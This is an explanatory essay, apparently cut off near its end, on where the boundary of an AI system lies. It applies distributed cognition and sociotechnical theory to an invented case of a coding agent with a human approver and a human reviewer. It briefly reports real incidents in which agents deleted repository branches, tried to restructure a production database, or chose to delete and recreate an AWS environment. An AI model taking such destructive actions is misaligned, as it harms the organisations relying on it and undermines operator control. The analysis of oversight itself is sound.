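# Are Human Operators Part of an AI System? Analyses from Distributed Cognition and Sociotechnical Systems Theory

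## The question and the people it concerns

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output, for example by running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Some people approve an agent's actions before they happen, some rated the outputs used to train its model, and some check its work afterwards. Whether these people are part of the AI system depends on where one draws the system's boundary, a problem several fields worked on before AI agents existed. Researchers in distributed cognition follow information as it passes through people and tools together. Sociotechnical systems theory deals with systems that need people and institutions as well as machines to perform their function. Safety engineers and lawyers have their own boundary rules and can reach different answers about the same person.

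### An invented case

A hypothetical company sells concert tickets online. It uses a coding agent, bought from an AI developer, to find and fix faults in its booking software.

Ana works in operations. She is an approving operator, a person whose consent the agent must obtain before it runs a command that could change something. Ben, a senior engineer, is a reviewing engineer, someone who checks an agent's finished work and can change how the agent is set up. He reads the agent's code changes before they go into the product, and he maintains a file of standing instructions for it, such as which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. The third group is the feedback raters, some two hundred people whom the AI developer paid about a year earlier to compare outputs of the model. The developer used their choices in training. Neither Ana nor Ben has met the raters, who have since moved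 on to other work, and most of the raters could not name the product that their choices went into.

Ana's and Ben's jobs, at least, have close counterparts in practice. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed from public documents how a leading AI company might use a coding agent on its own software. They assumed that a person ordinarily reviews the agent's code before the company integrates it, and that a person usually approves any command outside a list of permitted ones.

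### Approval, rating and code review

The model can only write a command as text, and the program around it, which engineers call the harness, determines what happens to that text. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the harness checks the command against rules that forbid commands, then rules that require asking the person, then rules that allow commands, and applies the first match. If the person must be asked, the harness shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a choice of answers. The person can say no, say yes, or say yes and not be asked again about commands of that form. For a shell command, the last answer creates a rule that also holds in later sessions, so one keystroke from Ana can approve commands that she will never see. She can usually add a comment as well. If she refuses, the model receives her comment as the reason and continues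 the task with it in its input, but if she approves, the comment reaches the model only after the command has run.

Ana has this job because her employer chose to have a person do it. In current versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A company that wants a person to approve actions has to select Manual mode, and even then many commands that only read files run without approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kinds of incidents the checks are meant to prevent. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent tried to restructure a production database, the live database that a service runs on.

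Rating happens much earlier. A rater sees a request with two outputs and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the higher score to the output that raters preferred. In the usual version, a gap of one point between two scores corresponds to a probability of about 73 percent that a rater would pick the higher-scoring output. The developer then has the language model produce new outputs, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The ticket company receives the resulting weights, and no rater sees what the agent does there.

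Code review is older than AI. Programmers keep their code in a shared repository that records every change, and a proposed change appears as a list of lines removed and added. A second programmer reads the list, asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects the change. Ben reviews the agent's work as he would a colleague's. If the same fault keeps coming back, he can also add a line to the standing instructions, and the model receives it as input in every later session. In Claude Code, such a file influences what the model attempts, but the harness enforces permission rules separately, so nothing in Ben's file can allow a command they forbid.

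### System, boundary and environment

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a hazard analysis manual for engineers, defines a system as a set of components that "act together as a whole to achieve some common goal". The environment is everything outside the system's boundary that affects the system or is affected by it. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a state of the system, while the wind and the nearby city are part of the environment, even though both affect whether anyone dies.

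Leveson and Thomas treat a system's boundary as part of a model that somebody makes, so it need not follow any physical edge. An airline's model of an airport contains check-in counters and taxiways, while the model of a business that rents space there contains shops and customers. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, calls the boundary an "arbitrary construct" that analysts define for their purposes. "Arbitrary" is too strong if it means that any boundary will do. Someone trying to predict whether the ticket company's software will keep working will predict badly if they leave out a part that this depends on.

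The unit of analysis is the set of people and things that an investigator studies as one system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a unit with four members, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the operational environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Their E covers the files and services on which the agent acts. It is part of the unit, so it is not "environment" in the sense just given. In the invented case, U is the ticket company, and no letter stands for Ana. Zhu and Cai allow that a human operator may approve actions on the delegator's behalf, but they treat the operator as distinct from the delegator and as interacting through the harness.

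A deployed AI system is a model together with whatever else is in operation to perform a stated function. This definition leaves open whether people are part of the system. Two other definitions settle the question in opposite ways. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) bases its definition of an AI system on the European Union's AI Act and counts only the machine, for instance a chain of software that takes in an image and returns a classification. It uses a second term, "AI-enabled system", for a larger whole that contains an AI system and may also contain human operators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" to cover models and data pipelines as well as review and approval processes, purchasing practices, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces.

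The narrow definition excludes Ana from the system whatever she does. The wide one includes her approvals, just as it includes the company's purchasing habits. Kroll and colleagues want to trace accidents to their organisational causes, and a wide definition is reasonable for that purpose. It is less useful for distinguishing a person who can stop a command from a business climate that makes stopping it unwelcome.

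### What depends on the answer

Suppose the agent is repairing a failed test. The model produces a command that empties and rebuilds a database, with the description "Reset the test database", but the command contains the live database's address. Ben's instruction file still lists this address for the test copy because he has not updated the file since the company moved its servers two weeks ago. Ana has already approved eleven resets that week. She approves this one too, and four hours of ticket orders disappear. The raters may also have preferred, a year earlier, outputs that went straight ahead over outputs that stopped to check, but nobody at the company can find out whether they did.

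Whether Ana counts as part of the system affects what kind of safety test could have predicted the loss. If she belongs to the environment, a tester can give the agent a few hundred tasks with nobody at the prompt and count the destructive commands the model produces. If she is part of the system, that count describes only one component. The tester then has to put a person at the prompt, with as many requests per hour as Ana gets and as little warning about which ones matter, and count the destructive commands that actually run. The two tests can rank models differently. A model that produces many bad commands may do little harm with an attentive operator, and a better model may do more harm if weeks without trouble lead the operator to stop reading the requests. For the same reason, Zhu and Cai object to treating the availability of a takeover button as evidence that somebody has effective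 control.

Developers mostly test in the first way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a field that largely measures speed, accuracy and throughput and treats human oversight as separate from system quality. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the whole company, including the developers who prompt and oversee the agent, and found hazards that a test of the model would not reveal. For example, a thirty-minute monitoring delay may be too long for an agent that acts quickly, and code review can miss the combined effect of many small changes on the company's safeguards because it judges each change separately. Their evidence consists of public documents about a generic company, and they expect other analysts to draw different boundaries and find different hazards. This evidence supports the claim that a wide boundary reveals new kinds of failure, but it does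 not show how common those failures are.

Flehmig and colleagues find the same omission in the arithmetic of risk. The classical expression is a list of accident scenarios, each with its likelihood and its consequences:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Nothing in the list represents how well the operator, the machine and the organisation work together. They propose to scale the list by a factor greater than 0 and at most 2. The factor is below 1 when the three fit together well, which lowers the risk, and above 1 when they fit badly, which raises it. They suggest what to look at, such as the operator's competence and the organisation's safety culture, but don't specify the function that would combine these into a number, so the factor can't yet be calculated.

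The boundary also determines whose errors count as the system's errors. This was disputed after an Amazon cloud service failed in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarized in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It added that the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool. Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

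"User error, not AI" makes sense only if the engineer and the access settings lie outside the AI system. If the system includes the agent, the engineer and the permissions, the same incident is a failure of one system whose parts combined badly. Amazon's remedy fits this broader definition better than its statement does, because one of the new safeguards, mandatory peer review for production access, adds a person to the process.

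Credit for successes also depends on whether the operator is counted as part of the system. When Ana refuses a destructive command, the log shows a system that worked if she is counted as part of it, and a system error that somebody happened to catch if she is not.

The question also affects who is blamed. Kroll and colleagues observe that operators often take the blame when the technical components worked as intended, whether or not the operators could have prevented the failure. They cite the Uber test car that struck and killed a person with a bicycle in 2018. The automated driving system had failed to recognise the victim, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs responsibility in this way, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The ticket company can end its inquiry with Ana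 if it treats her as an outsider who made a mistake, but if it treats her as part of what failed, it has to ask who wrote a prompt that showed "test database" above a live address, and who gave her so many prompts to answer. She did press the key, though, and the company can blame a part of the system as readily as an outsider.

### Three ways to draw the line

The tests for drawing the boundary fall into three families.

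- The **control criterion** draws it by who can determine or correct what happens; Leveson and Thomas, for example, advise engineers to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control.
- The **information-flow criterion** draws it by where information passes densely or sparsely, as when Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, following the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, puts boundaries where "the traffic is low".
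- The **accountability criterion** draws it by who must answer for the result, and the Eclipse Foundation's definition allows for a boundary that marks nothing more than a division of responsibility.

None of these texts discusses an approval prompt, so applying them to Ana is an extrapolation. Judged by control, she looks like part of the system, because the command does not run without her and the company that set up the arrangement decides what she sees, how she is trained and how many prompts she gets. Judged by information flow, she can fall outside it. Only a description, a command and a one-word answer pass between her and the agent, while the model and the code files exchange thousands of lines, and her prompt may well be the point in the process where the least information passes. But if she opened the files, checked the address and wrote back to the agent about what she found, much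 more would pass between them, and the case for placing the system's boundary at her prompt would weaken.

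## Stating what the system is for

Tests based on control and on information flow can place Ana on different sides of the system's boundary, but both assume that someone has already stated what the model, the software and the people are meant to do together. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from that statement in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*. They count something as part of a system if the system needs it to perform its intended function and if it is open to design.

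Kroes and colleagues were responding to a working paper from MIT's Engineering Systems Division, which described society both as a defining dimension of engineering systems and as their context. The paper let analysts put law, politics and economics outside the system for some purposes and inside it for others. Kroes and colleagues objected that this leaves open which purposes justify which choice and, when several parties are involved, whose purposes count.

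Kroes and colleagues hold that a collection of things is one system because of its function. Their main example is civil aviation. An analyst who counts only the hardware is left with aeroplanes, a runway, a luggage handling system and a booking system, and it is hard to name a technical relation between the booking system and the runway. These things belong together because people use them to move passengers, which also requires pilots, air-traffic controllers, maintenance staff, licences, laws and insurance. Kroes and colleagues reserve the term "socio-technical" for systems that need both people and institutions. They classify an aeroplane considered alone as needing a pilot but no institutions, and a tyre on its landing gear as needing neither.

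The design condition is harder to apply to people. Kroes and colleagues concede that a person as such may not be open to design, but training can redesign what the person does. The ticket company can't design Ana, but it can train her, change what the prompt shows her and send her fewer prompts.

The condition also leaves open who must be able to do the designing. The booking software needs the electricity grid and the payment network, and somebody can redesign both, so a literal reading includes them in the system. Kroes and colleagues come close to this reading when they list banks among the institutions that civil aviation needs. For a company that wants to test a coding agent, a narrower reading is more useful, in which the condition covers whatever the company itself can choose or change. This is similar to Leveson and Thomas's advice to include the parts over which the designers have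 some control.

### Four roles and the replaceability test

Kroes and colleagues distinguish four roles that a person can have in relation to a system. Someone who performs a sub-function, such as a pilot, does part of the work that the system's function requires and belongs to the system. Users, whose purposes the system serves, are outside it, and so are external designers, who draw up the design or set the norms that other designers follow. The fourth role is that of an insider who both performs a sub-function and redesigns the system. Kroes and colleagues count this person as part of the system, and they regard the role as a decisive break with traditional engineering practice, in which design happens at a central point outside the system.

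Users are outside the system, but without them it would have no function. Suppose someone uses a screwdriver as a chisel, the shaft breaks and injures them, and they complain. The maker will reply that the tool is for driving screws. Nobody can settle the dispute by examining the screwdriver alone, because what it is for depends on what its designers and users intend, and perhaps also on convention.

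Kroes and colleagues distinguish performers from users by imagining a machine in the person's place. An autopilot can replace a pilot and the aeroplane still carries its passengers, but replacing the passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd, because nobody would be travelling. The same person can be both performer and user. Someone who drives herself to another town is part of the transport system as its driver and outside it as its user. A person who only starts a device is not part of it. A lamp, for example, shines without help once someone has switched it on.

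The test works less well for designers. In 2004 Kroes and colleagues thought that replacing designers with hardware made as little sense as replacing users. Coding agents now do a good deal of software design, so this is no longer a reason to leave designers out of the system. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because an airline would lose its purpose if hardware replaced its passengers, whereas replacing an aircraft designer only changes who does some of the work. A better reason to leave designers out is that the system can keep performing its function after they have left, which is true whatever machines can do.

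### The ticket company under two functions

Kroes and colleagues wrote about cars and aeroplanes, so applying their rule to a coding agent is an extrapolation. Suppose the ticket company states the function as "propose code", meaning the system produces a change that might repair a fault. It could instead state the function as "deliver working software", meaning the fault disappears from the booking software that customers use. The system includes the same model and harness in both cases, but which people it includes depends on the function stated.

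| Person | "Propose code" | "Deliver working software" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, approving commands | Outside, unless a proposal has to pass tests first | Inside, as performer of a sub-function |
| Ben, reviewing changes | Outside, as user | Inside, as performer of a sub-function |
| Ben, maintaining the instruction file | Outside, as designer | Inside, as redesigner |
| Feedback raters | Outside | Outside |
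| Ticket buyers | Outside | Outside, as users |

Ben reviews changes the same way in both columns. If the system exists to propose code, its work is finished before he starts reading, and the proposals are for him. If it exists to deliver working software, a change delivers nothing until it is reviewed, so his review is one of the system's steps. The replaceability test gives the same result, because a second programmer or model could do the review and customers would still get their software. When Ben types "repair the refund page" into the agent, however, he is a user under either function, much like the driver who has somewhere to go.

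Whether Ana is part of the system under "propose code" depends on what the company means by "propose". The agent can read the files and write out a change without running anything that needs her consent. If the company expects a tested proposal, the agent has to run commands, some of which need her consent, so she is part of the system. Under "deliver working software", she is part of it as long as the company keeps Manual mode. Kroes and colleagues make this qualification themselves, noting that a sub-function is necessary given the current design and that a redesign can eliminate the person who performs it. Ana can do some of this redesign from within the system, because she removes part of her own job when she tells the harness not to ask again about commands of a certain form.

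Approving an agent once at the start of a four-hour job, after which it works alone, resembles switching on the lamp, while giving it twenty approvals an hour seems more like driving a car. Kroes and colleagues don't say how many approvals separate the two cases, but they ask whether the thing keeps going without the person. An agent that stops at every risky command until someone approves it cannot keep going without that person.

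The raters are harder to classify than the table suggests. Without their choices the model would have different weights, so in one sense the agent depends on them. But it depends in the same sense on the engineers who built its training software, and Kroes and colleagues leave such people out of the system. Their category of outside designers includes people who specify norms for other designers, and a rater's choice between two outputs is perhaps a very small norm of this kind. The raters do perform a sub-function if the function is "produce a model whose outputs people prefer", but that is the function of the AI developer's training process, which ended before the ticket company bought anything.

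The rule also conflicts with the replaceability test in Ana's case. If her job is to catch destructive commands, a machine can attempt it, and Anthropic's auto mode already gives it to a second model. But her company may have selected Manual mode because it wants an employee to consent to every risky command. The function is then closer to "deliver working software by steps that an employee has authorised", and a second model can't take her place because it isn't an employee. The rule includes her because the function needs her and the company can train her, but the test seems to exclude her because nothing can replace her. Ana differs from passengers, who are irreplaceable because the journey is for their benefit. Her consent is a step in somebody else's process, so the rule gives the more sensible answer here.

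### Who decides what a system is for

Kroes and colleagues end with a doubt about their own approach. It works when the function is well defined, as it usually is for a component, but they are much less sure what the function of an airport is, or whether anyone can speak of the "proper use" of a civil aviation system. In systems that large, many parties have their own view of the function, and generally none can impose it on the rest. Many of them also keep changing the system from inside, so nobody designs or controls it from one central view of its purpose.

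A single company can settle what its system is for more easily than an airport can, because its management can write a function down and hold employees to it. Disagreement inside the company can still move the system's boundary. Suppose the sales department wants faults repaired before Friday's ticket release, and the operations department wants nobody to touch live data. Ana's approval is an incidental delay if the function is "repair faults quickly", but it may be a safeguard the function needs if the function is "repair faults without damaging live data". Her approval is necessary for commands to run, because the settings require it. Whether it is also necessary to keep live data safe depends on how well she reads the prompts, and on the day of the database reset she did not protect anything.

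Kroes and colleagues also warn against choosing a boundary simply because it is practical for the task. Professional habits largely determine what seems practical, and these habits follow the existing division of labour, which may itself be part of the problem. At the ticket company, Ben works in engineering and Ana in operations. If engineering commissions a study of the coding agent, the study will probably cover the model, the instruction file and the code review, and stop where the department stops. The reset happened because an outdated address in Ben's file led to a prompt that Ana had little reason to distrust, so a study that stopped at engineering would leave out Ana's part in the accident.

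Their rule doesn't fully solve this problem, since somebody still has to word the function, and that person may have an interest in the result. An AI developer that describes its product as "a tool that proposes code" uses the verb "proposes" to leave out everyone at the ticket company. Kroes and colleagues offer a partial check, the use plan, which is the set of actions by which a thing is to achieve its purpose and is usually found in the manual. They regard the plan as inseparable from the thing. If the developer tells customers in the manual to have a person review every change before release, it has designed a process that includes a reviewer, even if its advertising describes the product differently. But a use plan records the designer's intentions, so a customer who skips the review is running a different system from the one in the plan.

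### People as components of a different kind

Historians of technology had put people inside technical systems well before this. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, called the sociotechnical system the engineer's field of action. His 1987 chapter had described power networks and similar large technical systems as webs of equipment, organisations, laws, scientific work and natural resources, all contributing to a common goal. Inventors, engineers, managers, financiers and workers are "components of but not artefacts in the system", as Kroes and colleagues quote from the chapter. People differ from the other elements because they are free to act. They often complete the feedback loop between what a system does and what it is for by noticing that the two no longer match and correcting the failure.

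Hughes's formula fits Ana and Ben quite well. The company relies on both of them to notice when the agent's work no longer serves its purpose, and both can refuse. Hughes's environment, as Kroes and colleagues report it, consists of things that either influence the system or are influenced by it, but don't interact with it. The raters belong there because they influenced the model, and nothing the agent does at the ticket company affects them. Ticket buyers are harder to place because they report faults and receive repairs, which looks like interaction. A literal use of Hughes's criterion might therefore include them in the system, although the function rule excludes them as users.

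Kroes and colleagues accept that people are components, but they object to a tendency in technology studies to treat people and machines as similar nodes in one network. Engineers can model hardware with physical laws and functional relations, but there are at least two competing approaches to modeling people. One describes them as following dispositions that circumstances trigger, and another describes them as choosing whatever option seems best. For a tester who has decided that Ana is part of the system, the choice of approach changes the losses they would predict from the same agent. A tester who gives her a fixed disposition might assume that she misses one bad command in twenty. A tester who expects her to choose the best option would predict that she reads less carefully after eleven harmless resets, because reading takes time and has found nothing.

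Ibo van de Poel, one of the four Delft philosophers, later extended the account to AI. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) start from three building blocks of sociotechnical systems: technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning formal or customary social rules rather than organisations. They then restate van de Poel's 2020 proposal that AI systems have two further building blocks, artificial agents and technical rules. Artificial agents adapt to inputs from their surroundings but have no intentions. Technical rules regulate these agents much as institutions regulate people.

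At the ticket company, the model in its harness would be an artificial agent. Ana's role rests on both an institution, the company's policy that a person approves risky commands, and a technical rule, the setting that makes the harness wait for her. If somebody changes the setting but not the policy, she is still officially part of the system, but commands run without her approval. Ben's instruction file is harder to classify. It addresses an artificial agent, but the model can fail to follow it, as a colleague can fail to follow a house rule. In that respect, it resembles an institution more than a permission setting.

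Van de Poel adds building blocks because AI can learn from its environment and adapt, while older sociotechnical systems adapt only through their people. The ticket company's agent fits this description in part, since it responds to whatever it finds in the files during a session. But the company does not retrain the model, and unless the agent keeps its own notes, little lasts from one session to the next except the code, the lines Ben writes in his file, and the permissions Ana has granted. Over months, then, this system still adapts largely through its people.

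Saying that a system includes human agents does not settle which humans belong to it. Kudina and van de Poel give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. How fairly the agency treats people depends partly on the algorithm, and partly on whether civil servants may deviate from its advice and whether citizens can object. Under the function rule, civil servants are users of a system whose purpose is to flag possible fraud, but they do part of the work of a system whose purpose is to decide fairly whom to accuse. Kudina and van de Poel also caution that people often cannot design a sociotechnical system from scratch and can only design interventions in it. The design condition should therefore require only that somebody can change the part, as the company can change Ana's prompts.

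### What engineering standards allow

Engineering definitions also allow an analyst to include an operator in a system, but do not require it. The current edition of standard 15288, which covers the life cycle of engineered systems, lists humans among the possible elements of a system, along with hardware, software, data and procedures (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023). It defines an operator as a person or organisation that performs a system's operations, and a note adds that an analyst may treat an individual operator, together with their knowledge and the job's procedures, as an element of the system. That element is thus a trained person with a procedure to follow, which is close to what Kroes and colleagues mean when they say that training can redesign a person's behaviour.

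Another note distinguishes operations *on* a system from operations *of* a system by whether the operating instructions lie within the system's boundary. On the natural reading, Ana performs operations of the system if the company counts its guidance on approvals as part of the system, and operations on the system if it does not. An analyst who follows the standard therefore has to decide whether the guidance is part of the system before deciding which kind of operations Ana performs.

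The standard allows one person to be operator and user, at the same time or in turn. *Human Systems Engineering (Part 2)* (2019), a training presentation from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), quotes more explicit wording from the standard about the boundary, saying that people can be viewed as "both users external to a system and as system elements". This matches the driver who is also the traveller, but "user" has a wider meaning here than for Kroes and colleagues. SEBoK's *User (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, reproduces the definition from the 2015 edition, which covers anyone who interacts with a system or benefits from it during its use. Ana interacts with the agent all day, so that definition makes her a user, even though she performs a sub-function and the software is not for her. An analyst who reads in a specification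 that "users are external" and applies this wider definition would mistakenly exclude her from the system.

The standard has a category for the raters, the enabling system, that Kroes and colleagues lack. An enabling system supports another system during some stage of its life but does not necessarily contribute directly to its function in operation. The standard's example is the production system that a product needs when it enters manufacture. The AI developer's training process, including the raters, fits this definition and counts as a separate system with its own life cycle. An analyst at the ticket company can therefore record that the agent depended on two hundred people's judgments without listing those people as parts of the system the company runs.

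## Tracing information through people and machines

Once an analyst has stated what a system is for, they can follow the information it uses from one person or device to the next. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this method, the basis of distributed cognition, aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. He had gone to sea to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first study period how much of the thinking was spread across the crew. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) therefore treated a ship's whole navigation team as one system that computes. He used "computing" broadly to mean creating, transforming and passing on representational states. A representational state is information in a particular form at a particular moment, such as a spoken number, a mark on a dial or a line in a log.

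### Fixing a ship's position

For most of a voyage, one sailor can do the navigation alone. Near land the ship needs a new position every few minutes, and the work takes about five people. The philosopher Olle Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, describes one round of it in slightly simplified form:

1. Two bearing takers each sight a landmark through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a hairline and a degree scale, and read off the landmark's direction, or bearing.
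2. They report the bearings over a telephone circuit.
3. The bearing timer-recorder writes the bearings in a log.
4. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.

The same information starts as an alignment in a sight, then becomes a spoken number, a written number and finally a pencil line. Each change is easy for the person who makes it, and the changes, made in this order, compute the ship's position. This works without the bearing taker knowing where the ship is or the plotter seeing the coast.

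Two lines are enough to give a position, but the crew uses three, which normally enclose a small triangle on the chart. A mistake in any line makes the triangle larger. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed teams on several ships and found that the members made surprisingly many mistakes, but that the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. The finished positions therefore showed little sign of these mistakes, and assessing each sailor alone would have underestimated the team's reliability.

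According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person needs three things to catch a mistake: access to the mistake or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and attention to spare. Perspective matters too. Bearing takers often work like "meter readers", reporting three digits without thinking of them as a direction, so they pass on numbers that they could have recognised as implausible. The plotter notices because he or she has to turn the digits back into a direction. Sailors also begin with the simplest jobs and move up along the path that the information takes, apparently without anyone having planned it. This helps because the person who sees an error has usually done the job that produced it.

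Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and checks their result against the physical world but does none of the computation. If the evaluator joined in, the team might make fewer errors but also catch fewer. Seifert and Hutchins treat this person as part of the system. Like the evaluator, Ana and Ben check work that something else produces. But the evaluator can watch the whole process, while Ana sees only what the harness displays.

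### Remembering speeds in a cockpit

A few years later, Hutchins applied the method to a mid-sized airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so the crew has to extend slats and flaps in stages as the aircraft slows to land. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. At 122,000 pounds, it is 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 knots with only the slats extended, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128 knots. If the aircraft flies too slowly for the current shape of its wings, it may stall, meaning it abruptly loses lift.

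About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, opens a booklet to the card for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. This pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot marks the speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial with small sliding markers called speed bugs. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls out the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle. Before landing, each pilot compares their own bugs with the card and the other pilot's dial.

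Hutchins argues that speed bugs give the pilots an easier task, which is to see whether a needle is close to a marker. He objects to the common description of the bugs as memory aids, because they do not improve the pilots' memory. The bugs keep their positions even if something distracts both pilots. He calls this the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a representational state inside the system, saves it and uses it to organise what they do later. A complete theory of individual memory would not explain the cockpit's memory.

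An orange bug inside the dial of the airspeed indicator marks the target speed for the final approach, and its base covers about ten knots of the scale. The pilot who is not flying has to call out any deviation of more than five knots, and can detect one by checking whether the needle still points at some part of the bug. Yet the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 did not set the width that makes this check possible, as Hutchins learned from the engineer who wrote them.

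Hutchins's account of the cockpit is stylised. He based it on the procedure in an airline's manual and his observations from more than 100 flights, and he says he can't tell how well the pilots also remember the speeds. The case therefore shows that the cockpit can keep the speeds without relying on the pilots' recall, but not that the pilots forget them. It also has a practical lesson for designers, because the pilots rarely thought of their speed as a number. According to *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000), manufacturers replaced the round dial in newer cockpits with a digital airspeed tape and inadvertently removed the features that pilots had been using.

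### From cases to a procedure

Hutchins left worked examples but no manual. An analyst needs to know the system's overall goal before imitating them, because it is hard to interpret people's actions as problem solving without knowing the goal. Blomberg credits this point to Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study human-computer interaction. Once the goal is stated, the examples suggest four steps.

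1. List the media that carry relevant information, including displays, files, paper, speech and people's memories. The analyst can observe most of these directly but has to infer what people remember.
2. Record each change of representational state. Note the form before and after, who or what makes the change, how long the new form lasts and who can perceive it. A spoken speed is gone in a second, while a speed bug stays where the pilot put it.
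3. Mark where someone could catch an error. The likeliest places are those where two representations of the same thing come together, as three bearings do on a chart. At each one, check whether the person there has the access, knowledge, attention and perspective that Seifert and Hutchins describe.
4. Look for what Hutchins calls "steep gradients in the density of interaction among media", places where dense exchange gives way to sparse exchange. These mark the boundaries.

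The fourth step takes judgment because the boundaries change with the task and the scale of analysis. While a bearing taker lines up a landmark, the unit consists of the sailor, the hairline and the degree scale. A moment later, the next task brings together a different set of media. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) suggests that intelligent systems at every level, from a brain to a community, have densely connected regions with sparser connections between them. An analyst will therefore find gradients in connection density between brain areas, between a person and a screen, and between departments, and has to choose a scale before treating any of them as the system's edge.

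Hollan and colleagues instead define the boundary of a process by the functional relationships among its elements, wherever those elements are. This usually gives the same answer as density, since things that work together tend to exchange a lot of information. But a channel that carries little information can still be essential, as in the extreme case of a one-word order to fire a gun.

Blandford and Furniss (2006) turned the approach into a fuller method for small teams, called DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork), which they developed in an ambulance control centre. Frameworks like this one add structure so that researchers and practitioners can apply distributed cognition more easily (Berndt, Furniss and Blandford, 2015). *Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments* lists the framework's five themes as information flow, artefacts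 and environment, physical layout, social interactions, and change over time.

The themes divide up the work of an investigation. For example, the protocol *Use of patient-held information about medication (PHIMed) to support medicines optimisation* assigns the exchanges between patients, carers and clinicians to the information-flow model, and the medication record that the patient keeps to the artefact model. At the ticket company, an analyst using the theme of change over time would look at Ben's instruction file, which was correct when he wrote it but wrong after the servers moved. Someone who recorded only the minute before the reset would probably miss the change.

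DiCoT has no test for who belongs to the system. *Using PVS to support the analysis of distributed cognition systems* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2015) applies a program for checking formal specifications to such systems, and starts from the premise that people are "inherent parts of the system". This is a safe assumption in an ambulance control room, which could hardly work without its staff. Making the same assumption about Ana would settle whether she is part of the system before the analysis began.

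### A command on its way to Ana

The database reset at the ticket company is short enough to trace in full. Neither Hutchins nor the developers of DiCoT analysed an approval prompt, so this trace applies their method to a new case.

| Medium | What it holds | Who or what could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's instruction file | The live database's address, labelled as the test copy | Ben, by comparing the file with the new servers |
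| The model's input | Ben's text and the task of repairing a failed test | The model, by looking up the address elsewhere |
| The model's output | A command with the live address, and the description "Reset the test database" | The harness, if it has a rule against this address |
| The prompt on Ana's screen | The command, the description and a choice of answers | Ana, if she knows which address is live |
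| Ana's keystroke | "Yes" | Nobody |
| The live database | No ticket orders from the last four hours | Anyone, but too late |

The prompt shows Ana both a description and a command, but she cannot use the description as an independent check on the command, because the model wrote both and took the label "test" from Ben's file. On a ship, each of the three bearings comes from a separate sighting, so a mistake in one shows up against the others. The cockpit also provides an independent check, because each speed card states the weight it is for and the aircraft's actual weight is displayed a few inches above it.

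The trace therefore suggests that the harness could query the server's identity and display it next to the address, a repair that doesn't depend on Ana's diligence. Seifert and Hutchins propose a similar change for bearing takers, who see only part of the compass scale in their sights. Displaying all 360 degrees would remind them that the digits represent a direction.

Ana meets some of the conditions for catching the error. She has access, because the address is on her screen. She knows which address is live only if someone told her about the move, and eleven harmless resets have given her little reason to pay attention. Her perspective is limited because nearly everything she knows about the command comes from text the model wrote, which also affects how much control she really has.

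The fourth step of the method seems to put her outside the system, because far less information passes through her prompt than between the model and the code files. Numerical measures could make this comparison exact, but the difference is large enough to see without them. It is less clear whether a steep drop in information flow at the prompt marks the edge of the system.

### The narrow channel inside the team

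Blomberg's objection to Hutchins bears directly on this. He separates four claims that writers on distributed cognition tend to run together:

- Ethnography: cognitive scientists have an inadequate picture of what minds do, and watching people at work can improve it.
- Computation: sociotechnical systems compute, and cognitive science should study them as units.
- Extended cognition: cognitive processes sometimes include things outside the skin and skull.
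- Agency: a whole sociotechnical system can be a kind of agent, with its own memory, perception and reasoning.

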